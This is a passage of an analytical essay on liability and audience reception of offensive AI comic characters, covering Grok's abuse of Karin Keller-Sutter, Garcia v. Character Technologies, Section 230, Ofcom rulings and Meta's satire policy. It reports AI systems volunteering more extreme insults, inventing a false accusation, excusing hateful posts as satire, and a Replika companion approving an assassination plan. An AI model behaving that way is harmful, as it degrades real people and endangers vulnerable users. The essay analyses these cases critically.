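The Swiss Penal Code also has a special rule for offences committed through the media. Normally only the author is liable. If prosecutors can't identify the author or bring him before a Swiss court, responsibility passes to the editor or whoever else was in charge of publication, and that person faces up to three years in prison for intentionally failing to prevent the publication. The rule wasn't written with chatbots in mind, so its effect here depends on who counts as the author. If it is the user, the rule would tend to protect X, because the user has already spoken to a Swiss newspaper. If the model composed the post and a model can't be an author, prosecutors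 have a reason to look at the company. A University of St. Gallen professor cited in World Radio Switzerland's *Karin Keller-Sutter looks to sue Grok* thinks the user is the most likely to face prosecution.

Jordi Calvet-Bademunt, of the think tank The Future of Free Speech at Vanderbilt University, objected to the complaint on free-speech grounds in Swissinfo's *Swiss government minister files digital abuse complaint against AI chatbot Grok*. He said free speech also covers "offensive, shocking or disturbing" statements, especially about politicians, and described the complaint as part of a wider trend of politicians pressing for control of AI. India confronted Google after a reply from its model suggested that some experts considered Prime Minister Modi's policies fascist, and Turkey partially blocked Grok over replies that insulted President Erdoğan, Atatürk and religious values.

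This is a serious objection. Keller-Sutter is one of the seven members of the Swiss government, and if the St. Gallen professor is right, the state could punish a pensioner for a post he removed within two days while X faces no penalty. Her spokesperson replied that the post was not part of political debate but "a pure denigration of a woman". That claim is more plausible for sexist obscenities than it would have been for Hervé Eon's placard about President Sarkozy. But some of the abuse concerned her work, and a court would have to read the whole post before deciding that it contained no political comment.

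The user asked for the roast, as X could point out, but by the published accounts Grok offered without being asked to write something more extreme or look for another victim. A prosecutor interested in the company's responsibility would learn more from that offer than from the insults, because the offer came from the way Grok works.

### Whether a chatbot's words are protected speech

An American company can argue more broadly that the First Amendment protects whatever its character says. A federal judge in Florida considered this argument in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which did not involve a comic character. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in February 2024. She alleged that he had become addicted to Character.AI, an app for talking to AI characters, and had fallen in love with one based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*.

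The company asked the court to dismiss the case. It compared its characters to the computer-controlled figures in video games, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025), and American courts treat video games as protected expression. On this view, a character's output is protected unless it falls into an exception such as incitement or obscenity. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, sets out this argument in *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*.

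On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead. She was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", because the defendants had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech". She did allow the company to invoke its users' right to receive the output. In a footnote she wrote that a chatbot is not a "person" and so has no protection under the Bill of Rights. An appeals court had said much the same in 1983 about Blackie, a talking cat whose owners objected to paying for a business licence in Augusta, Georgia. Garcia's lawyers had cited that case, as Midwestern Citizen's *When Chatbots Talk* recounts.

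Free-speech lawyers disliked the ruling. The free-speech group FIRE calls Judge Conway's First Amendment analysis "cursory" on its case page, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. In his blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman says that strings of words are obviously speech and that the judge should have asked who was speaking. He has a point, since it would be strange if a joke counted as speech in a paperback but not on a phone. But Conway had only declined to decide the question early in the case, and she never returned to it. The parties announced a settlement in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her order, and it doesn't bind other judges.

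Liability for what a comic character says depends heavily on whether the law treats the model's output as speech. If it does, the First Amendment would probably defeat a lawsuit over the synagogue line, because the line was neither incitement nor a serious threat. If it doesn't, the ordinary law on careless conduct and defective products applies, which does not require that a crime be imminent.

Conway allowed the product claims only where they arose from defects in the app, such as the lack of age checks, and not from "ideas or expressions within the app". Goldman calls that distinction illusory, because nobody can discuss the defects without discussing what the app does. If an app features a foul-mouthed panda, letting children reach it is fairly clearly a defect, but the panda's habit of threatening any place a user mentions could count as either a defect or an expression.

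In *Grok, Garcia, and Liability for Rogue AI*, a student article for a Minnesota law journal, Butler applies the *Garcia* ruling to the rape fantasies Grok generated about Will Stancil. She prefers suing the company to pursuing each user, since better filters would stop the harm at its source. But product liability mostly compensates people for physical injury or property damage. If a burglar had used Grok's lock-picking instructions and attacked Stancil, a claim based on *Garcia* would look promising. Someone who was only humiliated or frightened by a chatbot's output would normally need another kind of claim.

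In this setting, "the user asked for it" becomes a constitutional argument, because the company can say that users have a right to hear what they requested. The argument is fairly strong for an adult who enjoys having a panda character insult him, but much weaker when the person harmed never asked to hear the material, as with Stancil or the family of Diogo Jota.

### Section 230 and the question of who wrote the joke

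Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 US law, is why Americans rarely succeed in suing a social network over what its users post. It bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information provided by "another information content provider". The law defines such a provider as anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information. Section 230 doesn't block federal criminal prosecutions.

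X is immune from most civil claims over a cruel joke that a user posts about a neighbour, because the user created it. When Grok writes the joke, X's parent company made the program that generated the words. The company could argue that the model merely rearranges other people's writing at a user's request, much as a search engine extracts a line from a web page, but the model produces sentences that appear on no web page. During oral argument in *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch similarly suggested that AI-written poetry and polemics go beyond selecting or digesting other people's content. The Supreme Court didn't rule on the question.

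Courts have long asked whether a service contributed materially to what makes the content unlawful. In a 2008 case about the flat-sharing site Roommates.com, a federal appeals court denied immunity for a questionnaire that required users to state preferences about their flatmates' sex and sexual orientation, but granted it for a comments box where users could write anything. A general chatbot that repeats a user's insult is a little like the comments box, while a character instructed to be vicious is closer to the questionnaire.

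This defence depends on someone else having supplied the content, so the user's request is a company's best evidence for it. But a typical roast prompt supplies only a name and a demand. The false accusation about Hillsborough, which no quoted prompt requested, would be especially hard to attribute to the user.

Congress may make the question moot by repealing Section 230. Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft of March 2026, the Trump America AI Act, would repeal it two years after enactment, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*. X would then lose its Section 230 protection for human posts as well.

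### The Online Safety Act

Britain regulates the service more than the individual post. The Online Safety Act requires platforms to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content, and to take such content down quickly once they know of it. Ofcom can fine a company that fails in these duties up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. It opened a formal investigation of X over Grok's sexualised images on 12 January 2026, two months before the football roasts.

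The Act treats material that a user makes with an automated tool as user-generated. A user's request therefore helps bring a Grok post within the Act, so pointing to that request does not help X. Because a bot has no mind of its own, the Act requires a platform judging whether a bot's post is illegal to consider the mental state of the person who can be assumed to control the bot. With Grok, that might be the user who requested the post or the company that runs it, and the two could have had very different intentions.

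None of this makes the football posts illegal. English libel law doesn't protect the dead, and a club's supporters are too large a group to sue over an insult to all of them. The Act's main duties towards adults concern illegal content, so a vile but lawful post may not breach them. The duties towards children also cover abuse based on characteristics such as race and religion. Grok's remark that football fans "aren't protected" is partly right under that rule, but its rants about Islam and Hinduism concern religion, which is one of the characteristics the rule covers.

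These duties may not apply to the panda's private chats. As Parliament passed it in 2023, the Act did not cover a chatbot that talks to one user at a time, unless the chatbot also searches the web, produces pornography or lets users share its output with each other.

### The American draft on unintended actions

The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in the US Congress, would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*. The bill is still a discussion draft, with two Democratic sponsors and one Republican, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. It would set a minimum that states could exceed, according to Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

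"Third parties" fits the people a character roasts, who never agreed to any terms of service, but "actions" fits a roast less well. In the announcement, Jacobs complains of models that break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems, which is very different from telling a dirty joke. "Unintended" is also a problem. If a developer tells a character to insult anyone a user names, the insult is hardly unintended, so the rule might miss that reckless company while catching a careful one whose character insulted someone by mistake. Other laws would then have to deal with the reckless company.

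If the final text makes liability depend on what the developer intended, a user's request would matter less than it does under Section 230. The bill would also apply to the makers of frontier models, the most capable systems, but many comic characters come from small firms that rent these models.

Two other proposals could fit comic characters better. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act (reported by Wu, 2026, in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*) would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. The AI LEAD Act (mentioned in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*) would apply product liability law to AI systems and let victims of chatbot harms sue.

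### What a developer can control

The same few facts are likely to matter under most of these theories, starting with the character's design. In *Garcia*, Conway found that releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk that the defendants were in a position to control. A developer decides whether a character accepts real names, whether it offers to go further and whether its replies appear in public. The character's instructions could also become evidence, and one such as "spare nobody" would look bad for the developer in court.

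Warnings help in a narrower way. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in 2025 after ChatGPT invented accusations against a radio host, partly because the company had told users that the output could be wrong. A "comedy, not fact" label could similarly show that no reasonable user took a reply literally. But it does nothing for a person the character degrades or threatens, who may see only a screenshot without the label.

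Knowledge of earlier incidents could hurt a company most. Google employees had raised concerns in 2021 about users reading too much into a model's text, and Conway thought these concerns supported an inference that Google, which Garcia had also sued, knew the product was defective. A company would not be safer if it avoided testing its character, because negligence also covers risks that a sensible firm would have discovered.

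X already had notice of this risk when the user asked about Keller-Sutter, because the football clubs' complaints about the same sort of request had made news two days earlier. Some unanswered prompts suggested that X had responded by blocking the English word "vulgar". If so, the block would not have stopped a request in German.

Speed of removal matters most for public posts. Some of the football posts were still visible the day after the complaints, and in the Swiss case it was the user who deleted the post. With a private voice chat, the company has nothing to take down, so the nearest equivalent is how soon it rewrites the character's instructions after the first complaint.

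## How audiences take a bigoted or violent comic character

Several of the legal tests depend on how listeners would understand a joke, which judges usually have to guess. Researchers have been asking listeners directly since the early 1970s, when an ideal subject appeared on American television.

### Archie Bunker's admirers

In the first episode of the sitcom *All in the Family*, which aired on CBS in January 1971, the main character, Archie Bunker, used slurs for black people, Jews, Puerto Ricans and the Irish. An announcer told viewers that the show would expose the absurdity of prejudice by making it "a source of laughter", and the producer, Norman Lear, argued that this would reduce prejudice. The sociologist Charles Moskos thought the show would give tolerant liberals an easy escape from their own prejudices and confirm those of bigots.

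Neil Vidmar and Milton Rokeach surveyed viewers in 1972 and published the results in 1974. *The Relationship of Dogmatism Scale Responses to the Detection of the Satire* (Johnson, 1976) reports that they questioned 237 white pupils at a high school in a small Midwestern town and 130 Canadian adults chosen at random from voting records. They measured prejudice with six questions and split the viewers at the median into a more prejudiced and a less prejudiced group.

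More and less prejudiced viewers found the show about equally funny. But in both countries the more prejudiced viewers were more likely to admire Archie more than Mike, his liberal son-in-law, and to think that Archie won in the end. Other differences were statistically significant in only one country. Prejudiced Americans watched more often and were more likely to say that Archie made more sense than Mike. Prejudiced Canadians were more likely to excuse Archie's slurs and less likely to notice that the show was making fun of him.

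According to Longreads, most bigoted viewers didn't see the programme as satire. Johnson gives a less dramatic account, in which most people even in the more prejudiced groups said that Mike made more sense.

Later surveys confirmed part of this. John Brigham and Linda Giesbrecht questioned 118 white and 71 black adults in a Southern city in 1973. Prejudiced white viewers again liked Archie and thought his racial views valid, but racial attitudes were not strongly related to how often people watched. The black viewers who enjoyed the show most also disagreed with Archie most. Johnson's own survey of 90 pupils at a Dallas private school, 33 of them Jewish, supported none of its hypotheses. So there is fairly good evidence that bigots liked Archie because they agreed with him, but much less that the show attracted them. None of these surveys can show whether watching made anyone more or less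 prejudiced, because each measured viewers' attitudes only once.

Stuart Surlin interviewed 265 viewers in Athens, Georgia, and his findings bear more directly on how to write a character. Dogmatic viewers tended to agree with the characters they liked, while less dogmatic viewers could like Archie and still disagree with him. The dogmatic viewers may have liked him because they already agreed with him, or his charm may have made his opinions more persuasive. If it was his charm, a lovable panda's opinions would also become more persuasive to such viewers.

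### Colbert and the missing wink

From 2005 the comedian Stephen Colbert played a pompous conservative pundit on *The Colbert Report*, almost never breaking character. LaMarre, Landreville and Beam (2009), in *The Irony of Satire*, showed 332 students at a Midwestern university a three-minute clip of him interviewing Amy Goodman, a left-wing radio host. Colbert introduced her as a "super liberal lefty" and told her that conservatives were right and liberals wrong. The students then rated how far they thought he meant what he said.

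The more conservative the students were, the more they thought that Colbert was only pretending to joke and meant what he said about liberals. They were also more likely to think that he personally disliked liberalism. The effect was modest, with ideology explaining about 6 per cent of the variation in whether students thought he meant it, after the researchers controlled for sex, race, age, income, party and how often the students watched the show. Frequent viewers were less likely to think he meant it, but someone who first meets a comic character in a screenshot doesn't have that familiarity.

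In an interview for WNYC Studios' *Truth or Satire*, LaMarre explained that conservatives knew Colbert was parodying a conservative but believed his real target was liberal thinking. This corrected newspaper reports that they were too dim to notice the parody. They also found him just as funny as liberals did. Laughter therefore doesn't show how people understood a joke, which weakens it as evidence that the joke was harmless. The Supreme Court used laughter as such evidence in *Watts*.

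LaMarre and colleagues attribute this to Colbert's deadpan delivery. Jon Stewart, who hosted *The Daily Show*, laughed at himself and moved in and out of character, so viewers could tell where he stood, whereas Colbert left them to decide. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it because it had no Stewart clip for comparison. The researchers also found that students' opinions on war reporting matched those they attributed to Colbert. They suggest that Colbert may have influenced the students, but the students could just as easily have assumed that he agreed with them.

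### Jokes as permission

The psychologist Thomas Ford has studied what people do after hearing a joke about a disparaged group. According to his prejudiced norm theory, listeners who accept the joke as unserious drop the critical attitude they would take to the same opinion stated plainly. They also learn that the people around them treat discrimination lightly. In this account, listeners who are prejudiced but normally hide it for fear of disapproval now feel safer acting on it, while those without the prejudice have none to release. In The Conversation, Ford compares social norms to a rubber band that sexist humour stretches to include behaviour that was previously outside it.

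Ford and three graduate students tested this in two experiments published in 2008 (abstract in Discover's *NCBI ROFL*). In the first, participants read sexist jokes, sexist statements that weren't funny, or neutral jokes, and then said how much they would give to a women's organisation. Hostile sexism, meaning open antagonism towards women, predicted the amount only after the sexist jokes. This fits the theory, since the serious statements gave readers no reason to relax their judgement.

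In the second experiment, participants watched comedy skits and were asked to cut the budgets of student organisations. After sexist skits, but not neutral ones, the more hostile men cut more from the women's group and tended to think their peers would approve. Ford says in Newswise's *Sexist humor no laughing matter, researcher says* that sexist humour acts as a "releaser" of prejudice, but he doesn't claim that it creates prejudice.

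In later experiments by Ford and his colleagues, the effect of a joke depended on its target. People prejudiced against Muslims discriminated against them more after anti-Muslim jokes than after neutral ones, but jokes about terrorists did not increase discrimination against terrorists. Anti-gay jokes had a similar effect on people prejudiced against gay people, while jokes about racists did not lead anyone to punish a racist student organisation. Ford thinks the groups most at risk are those that society is only gradually coming to accept, because many people still have mixed feelings about them and look to others for guidance. Disapproval of terrorists is already socially acceptable, so a joke does not make people freer to express it.

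*Scrutinizing sexism in comedy under the lens of social identity threat* (Weber, Klingelhoefer and colleagues, 2025) tested a related prediction and found no support for it. The study, whose hypotheses were registered in advance, randomly assigned 384 online participants to one of two clips of about 80 seconds by the American comedian Anthony Jeselnik. One contained a rape joke about his girlfriend, and the other had jokes about babies on aeroplanes and the attacks of 11 September. Participants rated the clips equally funny and equally inappropriate, but rated the one with the rape joke far more sexist.

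The sexist clip made no difference to benevolent sexism, the patronising belief that women are delicate and need protection. It may have made women less interested in leading a group task. Women who watched it were less interested than men who watched it, while the other clip produced no such gap. But the effect was small, and the difference between women who saw the two clips narrowly missed statistical significance.

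Weber and colleagues didn't repeat the 2008 experiments or measure hostile sexism, the attitude on which Ford's results depend. They say their findings aren't strong evidence for or against his theory. They also cite a 2018 study in which sitcoms with sexist humour increased both kinds of sexism. Other experiments have supported Ford's account, though several come from his own group. Disparaging jokes probably make some already hostile people behave worse for a short time, but the evidence that such jokes change anyone's beliefs is weak.

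The evidence that comedy reduces prejudice, as Lear hoped it would, is weaker still. In the 1940s Eunice Cooper and Marie Jahoda interviewed prejudiced people in depth about satirical messages that promoted tolerance. According to Johnson, these people avoided the comparison with themselves, changed the subject, dismissed the message or didn't understand it. Ford's experiments suggest that a joke against bigots is less risky than a joke against the people bigots dislike, but they don't show that it makes bigots any less prejudiced.

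### Irony as cover for extremists

Colbert left his audience to work out that he didn't mean what he said. Extremists use the same uncertainty when they say what they mean and call it a joke if anyone objects. Some admit this, including the American white nationalist Nick Fuentes. He said in a video that irony gives "a lot of cover and plausible deniability" for his movement's views, and mentioned Holocaust denial in particular, according to AlterNet's *Here’s how the Proud Boys weaponize irony to pretend they're 'funny dudes'* (2021).

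Shared jokes give the far right more than deniability. A Global Network on Extremism and Technology article on memes (GNET, 2023) argues that they also bind members together and dull their reaction to violent ideas. Even jokes that appear to attack the movement can be ironic. *He Looks Like a Clown* (Molas, 2021) discusses far-right Reddit users who made fun of fascists, and explains that irony lets people disclaim an idea while continuing to promote it.

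In *It's not funny anymore*, a paper for the European Commission's Radicalisation Awareness Network, Fielitz and Ahmed (2021) argue that this kind of humour numbs people to violence and lowers the threshold for committing it. The men who attacked mosques in Christchurch, shoppers in El Paso and a synagogue in Halle had no criminal records and belonged to no extremist organisation. They came from online subcultures with a cynical sense of humour, and their manifestos borrowed its expressions.

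The evidence for this last step is mostly interpretation. Fielitz and Ahmed look back at what killers had been reading, but a very large number of other people saw the same memes and attacked nobody. They call humour a "potential factor". Their argument is much more convincing on recruitment and disguise, where the activists' own statements support it.

A chatbot that writes outrageous lines on request could supply this kind of material with little effort. The person who posts it then has two excuses, that it was a joke and that a machine wrote it. Grok generated the joke excuse itself when it described its "MechaHitler" posts as "pure satire". It had no beliefs to hide, but a neo-Nazi could still enjoy the posts at face value.

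### Jaswant Singh Chail and Sarai

On Christmas Day 2021, a police officer found a 19-year-old in a metal mask walking through the private grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. Jaswant Singh Chail told the officer he was there to kill the Queen. Earlier that month, he had created a companion named Sarai on Replika, an app for talking to artificial partners, and told it about his plan. The judge's sentencing remarks in *Rex -and- Jaswant Singh Chail* (Hilliard, 2023) set out his conversations with Sarai and the dates needed to assess any claim about cause.

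Chail told a psychiatrist that he conceived the plan in early 2021, mainly to avenge the Amritsar massacre of 1919. That spring he applied for jobs in the military and the Ministry of Defence Police, some of them to get closer to the royal family. He bought the crossbow on 9 November. He didn't join Replika until 2 December.

Three days later he told Sarai that he was an assassin and asked whether she still loved him. On 13 December he asked whether she thought he was mad, and she said no. On 22 December he asked about going after his target earlier than planned, and she told him this would be all right. But on 11 December she had told him that his purpose was to live. On Christmas Eve she said she would never let him die, then agreed that they would be united in death.

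Dr Brown, a psychiatrist at Broadmoor secure hospital, thought Chail's loneliness and depression had made him especially vulnerable to the encouragement the chatbot, Sarai, appeared to give. Chail told Brown that being united with Sarai after death was quite a big motive. Professor Blackwood, instructed by the prosecution, disagreed with the hospital's doctors about whether Chail was psychotic, but he too thought the chatbot's supportive replies may have reinforced Chail's intentions.

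Hilliard concluded that Chail had become psychotic by the day of the offence, but had the idea of killing the Queen before he became ill. Hilliard sentenced him to nine years in custody, starting in hospital, with a further five years on licence.

The dates show that Chail did not get the idea of murder from Sarai, his Replika chatbot, but it may have kept him committed to the plan. No one can know whether he would have gone ahead without it. Chail had heard voices since childhood and told doctors that imaginary figures had also encouraged him, so the chatbot's influence is hard to separate from theirs. The court was not deciding whether Replika was to blame.

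The same companion may also have helped to stop him. Chail told police that he came out of hiding in the grounds because he remembered her saying that his purpose was to live, and the judge accepted his account. That gives developers little reassurance, because the character had been equally ready to approve an earlier attack.

Sarai was a romantic companion, not a comic one, but the case shows how badly a fictional tone can mislead. Chail called himself a Sith, after the villains of *Star Wars*, and intended to become "Darth Chailus". A model could easily take most of that for role play, and Sarai had suggested a romantic role play on 9 December. But the Queen was real, and before he named her to Sarai, Chail had mentioned trying out something to hide his scent.

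### From the television to a private chat

Archie Bunker's lines were the same for every viewer, and other characters, such as Mike, answered him. A bigoted viewer could admire Archie, but had to ignore Mike and couldn't make Archie say anything worse. A user alone with a comic chatbot can keep asking until the reply suits him, and no other character argues back unless the developer writes one. The tendency to hear what one already believes therefore probably carries over to chatbots, and may well be stronger there because the text adapts to the user. None of the experiments described above tested this with a chatbot.

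If the deadpan explanation is right, it also applies to AI characters. A panda that never breaks character gives users as little help in telling whether it is joking as Colbert gave his viewers. It also has no known performer whose interviews a doubtful user could look up.

Ford's mechanism is less certain to apply in private, because it depends on what listeners think other people will tolerate, and a private conversation with a panda character gives them little evidence of that. Users might still treat a large company's product as a guide to what is acceptable, but that is a guess. Grok's public replies are much closer to Ford's experiments, because a reader sees the joke with the likes and laughing comments beneath it. Public replies are also more useful to extremists, who need an audience for their deniable jokes.

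Exposure was also much shorter in Weber's study, where participants watched a comedian for little more than a minute, while Chail talked to Sarai for three weeks and asked her about his plans. He wrote in his journal that he had been lying to almost everyone except her. A stand-up comedian rarely hears such a confession, but a private character may be the only one who does. If the character treats it as the start of another comic routine, nobody else is there to notice.

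## How broadcasters and platforms moderate comedy

Staff at broadcasters and social networks decide whether to keep a joke by judging its words and setting. They can't run an experiment first, and people are often already angry. Most of the jokes they rule on are legal, so their decisions are a better guide than court judgments for anyone deciding what a comic character may do.

### Jo Brand and the battery acid

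In May 2019 a protester threw a milkshake over Nigel Farage, the leader of the Brexit Party. On 11 June the comedian Jo Brand appeared on *Heresy*, a BBC Radio 4 panel show whose guests argue against whatever the studio audience believes. She said that certain unpleasant characters in politics were very easy to hate, and wondered "why bother with a milkshake when you could get some battery acid". She immediately added that she wasn't going to do it and it was "purely a fantasy", but she did think milkshakes were pathetic. Ofcom's *Heresy* (2020), the regulator's assessment of the complaints, includes the exchange.

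Nigel Farage accused Jo Brand of inciting violence with a joke about battery acid. The Metropolitan Police received an allegation of incitement on 13 June, considered it and took no further action, according to Chortle's *Jo Brand won't face police action over battery acid joke* (2019). The BBC at first defended the programme, saying that its panellists often say provocative things they don't mean and that staff had considered the episode carefully before broadcast, but it announced in the same statement that it was editing the programme.

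The BBC's Executive Complaints Unit then partly upheld 20 complaints. It rejected the charge of incitement because Brand had disowned the idea immediately and the episode as a whole argued for more civility in politics. But because Britain had a serious problem with acid attacks, the unit decided that the joke was more offensive than the programme could justify and that someone should have cut it before transmission. The unit also said that no subject should be beyond the scope of comedy, given the right context and treatment, as BBC News' *Jo Brand battery acid joke 'went too far', BBC rules* reports.

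Ofcom considers complaints about the BBC only after the BBC has dealt with them. It had received 444 by August 2019, but only six had completed that process when it ruled in January 2020. Ofcom agreed with the BBC on the rule against material likely to encourage crime. A second rule allows offensive material if the context justifies it. Ofcom accepted that the line, taken alone, could suggest to protesters that they throw acid, and it took the attacks and the hostile political mood into account. But it gave more weight to the show's title, its many years on air, Brand's reputation for acerbic satire and the presenter's introduction, which promised that the guests would "wee on the floor". Ofcom concluded that regular listeners would have expected this kind of humour, and it did not investigate further.

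The BBC's own unit was therefore stricter than Ofcom, although the two agreed on the facts and on incitement. They were partly answering different questions, since the unit was judging what the BBC should have broadcast and Ofcom was deciding whether to pursue a broadcaster. Ofcom's argument about expectations is stronger for people who chose to listen than for a victim of an acid attack who reads the joke in a newspaper the next day. Ofcom criticised the unit for not explaining in detail why it thought the offence went too far, an omission that left other producers with little guidance.

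Both bodies relied on Brand's disclaimer. It was fairly weak, because she returned to the joke immediately, but it told listeners that she knew she was describing a fantasy. The published part of Bad Rudi's synagogue reply has no such signal. Brand's programme was also edited before broadcast, and the complaints unit criticised the failure to remove the line at that stage. A chatbot's replies get no similar check before users see them unless its developer builds one.

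### Meta's satire exception

Facebook's hate speech rules used to have an exception for humour. The company dropped it around July 2020 because it couldn't define what people find funny in a way that its moderators could apply to so many posts. It kept a narrower exception for satire, meaning irony, exaggeration, mockery or absurdity used "with the intent to expose or critique people, behaviors, or opinions". The published rules didn't mention the satire exception.

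The exception became public through a dispute over a meme. On Christmas Eve 2020, an American user posted a version of the "two buttons" meme, in which a sweating character can't decide which red button to press. The user had replaced the character's face with a Turkish flag. One button read "The Armenian Genocide is a lie" and the other "The Armenians were terrorists that deserved it". One moderator classed the post as hate speech and another as cruelty to victims. Facebook removed it for cruelty, then changed the reason to hate speech on appeal without telling the user.

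The user appealed to the Oversight Board, an independent body whose rulings on individual posts bind Facebook. The Board's 2021 decision, *“Two buttons” meme*, ordered the company to restore the post. The majority read the cartoon as a whole. People use this meme to point out contradictions, and here the flag attributed both statements to the Turkish government, which could hardly claim both that the killings never happened and that the victims deserved them. The sarcastic "thinking face" emoji supported this reading. The majority also thought satire would lose some of its effect if people had to declare their intent.

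The minority thought the user might have been endorsing the statements. They accepted that satire depends on ambiguity, but argued that its target should be clear.

The majority probably read this cartoon correctly, because somebody who believed both statements would have little reason to show the flag sweating. But the minority's principle is useful to a developer. A character can leave its audience unsure about many things, as Colbert did, but if they can't tell whether it is mocking the bigot or the bigot's victims, some of them will enjoy it as mockery of the victims.

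The Board told Facebook to publish the exception and give moderators enough time and local knowledge to apply it. Meta (2023) lists the company's replies from June 2021. By then it had held more than 20 consultations with comedians, satirical publications, academics and others. Participants said that intent matters most but is hard to assess, that a joke's target is often a clue to it, and that "simply derogatory" material isn't satire. Meta promised a framework for its regional and specialist teams, but said it could not immediately extend such reviews to its ordinary moderators because that would leave them less time for the most serious cases.

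Under its current policy, *Hateful conduct*, Meta may allow satire that would otherwise break its rules, but only if the joke ridicules the offending elements or attributes them to someone else whom it is mocking or criticising. Moderators can apply this more easily than the old definition because they start with the offensive part of the joke and check whether the joke ridicules it. The Turkish cartoon does ridicule its offensive part, but Bad Rudi's synagogue line does not, because the panda doesn't attribute the arson to anyone it is making fun of. Meta handles serious calls for violence under a separate policy.

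### What YouTube and TikTok allow

YouTube's *Harassment & cyberbullying policies* has an exception for insults in "scripted satire, stand up comedy, or music (such as a diss track)", but adds that this "is not a pass to harass someone and claim 'I was joking.'" The policy otherwise bans mocking the death of an identifiable person, as Grok's post about Diogo Jota did. A user's request for a "vulgar roast" doesn't obviously make the result a scripted performance.

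YouTube's *Hate speech policy* may allow hate speech if the video satirises it, but the context must be in the video's images or sound, not just in its title or description. This is sensible because clips can be shared without their titles or descriptions, just as screenshots of a chatbot's replies can be shared without the rest of the conversation. The same policy treats implied calls for violence as real threats.

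TikTok's rules depend more openly on whether the target is real. The guidelines that took effect in September 2025, attached to TikTok's *Terms of Service Report* (2026), allow "criticism and satire of hateful acts or ideologies". The harassment section allows fiction or art "unless it's used to target or harm a real individual", and the violence section allows it unless its purpose is to promote real-world violence. The guidelines also forbid degrading people who have been through a tragedy, which would cover much of what Grok wrote about the football disasters. TikTok gave notice that a new version would replace these guidelines on 24 September 2026, according to the policy tracker page *Community Guidelines* (2026).

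TikTok also restricts some posts instead of deleting them. It can leave up statements that may demean a protected group, or profane hostility towards a private individual, but it shows them only to adults and doesn't recommend them in its main feed. A chatbot's developer has a similar choice, since a line that is acceptable in an adult's private chat may be unacceptable in a public reply.

These rules are easier to write than to apply to an enormous number of posts. TikTok has begun using language models as moderators and says they can be faster, more precise and more consistent than people. It gives no figures for comedy, where Meta's consultants thought human reviewers with local knowledge mattered most.

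### The AI sitcom that Twitch suspended

*Nothing, Forever* was a computer-generated parody of *Seinfeld* that ran day and night on Twitch, a live-streaming site. A language model wrote the dialogue, and blocky animated figures performed it. Between scenes, a character named Larry Feinberg did stand-up. In February 2023 he told his audience that he was thinking of doing a bit about how being transgender was a mental illness, and another about transgender people ruining society. He then said that nobody was laughing and that he would stop. Twitch suspended the channel for 14 days.

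The makers, a small company called Mismatch Media, said the routine didn't reflect their opinions and gave a technical explanation. The show normally used Davinci, the most capable version of OpenAI's GPT-3. When Davinci had an outage, they switched to Curie, a smaller and weaker version, to keep the show running. They had also mistakenly believed that OpenAI's content moderation system was checking the scripts.

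No writer had planned the scene as satire, and Larry often told jokes that nobody laughed at. A human writer could have defended the scene as a satire on bad comedians, since the comedian reaches for bigoted material, gets silence and gives up. Under Meta's current rule, a moderator would have to ask whether the bigotry was the butt of the joke. Moderators of human comedy use the target, the form and the performer's record to work out what someone meant. When a model writes the joke, they can assess only how it comes across and how carefully the model's makers prepared for it.

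### Consent and the right of reply in a roast

Much of what people say in a roast would be abuse anywhere else. Three conventions make it acceptable: the subject has agreed to take part, the audience knows that insults are part of the form, and the subject traditionally speaks last and insults everyone back. On Reddit's RoastMe forum, people who want strangers to insult them post a photograph of themselves holding a handwritten sign, so that nobody can submit someone else without their consent. YouTube's *A look at how we treat educational, documentary, scientific, and artistic content* similarly says that a roast may include even slurs if the subject "is visible as a willing participant".

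A person who agrees to be mocked consents only for themselves. The American footballer Tom Brady agreed to a live roast on Netflix in 2024 and said afterwards that he had liked the jokes about himself but not the way other jokes affected his children.

A user who asks a rude panda to insult him meets all three conditions, since he can answer back or close the app. Jokes about Karin Keller-Sutter met none of them. She hadn't agreed to the jokes, people could see the post without knowing about the prompt, and she replied with a criminal complaint. Jota could not reply.

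### The trouble with punching up

Satire of the powerful doesn't need consent, and many comedians defend it as "punching up", which means mocking people with more power than you have, as opposed to "punching down" at people with less. Meta reports that the people it consulted said true satire does not punch down. The principle works well as a rough guide. It explains why Hervé Eon's placard about President Sarkozy seems fair and a wealthy comedian's joke about refugees often doesn't.

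People disagree about whether some comedy targets the powerful or the powerless. The French magazine *Charlie Hebdo* has long published crude cartoons of the prophet Muhammad. In 2015, a few months after gunmen murdered members of its staff, the American cartoonist Garry Trudeau accused it of punching downward at a powerless minority. Its defenders replied that it was attacking organised religion, which is powerful. Each side had a point, because Islam is a powerful world religion and many French Muslims are poor and face discrimination.

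The same person can also be powerful in one way and vulnerable in another. Grok's abuse of Keller-Sutter was about her sex as well as her office. The politicians in Brand's joke had power, but acid would injure them as it would anyone else.

The principle is even harder to apply to a machine, which has no social position of its own. If Grok takes the position of its owner, one of the richest men in the world, it would have almost nobody above it to mock. A more useful question for a developer is what the joke criticises. A joke about a minister's budget criticises something she did with her power, while an obscenity about her body would be much the same if she were a cashier.

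### What strict filters cost comedians

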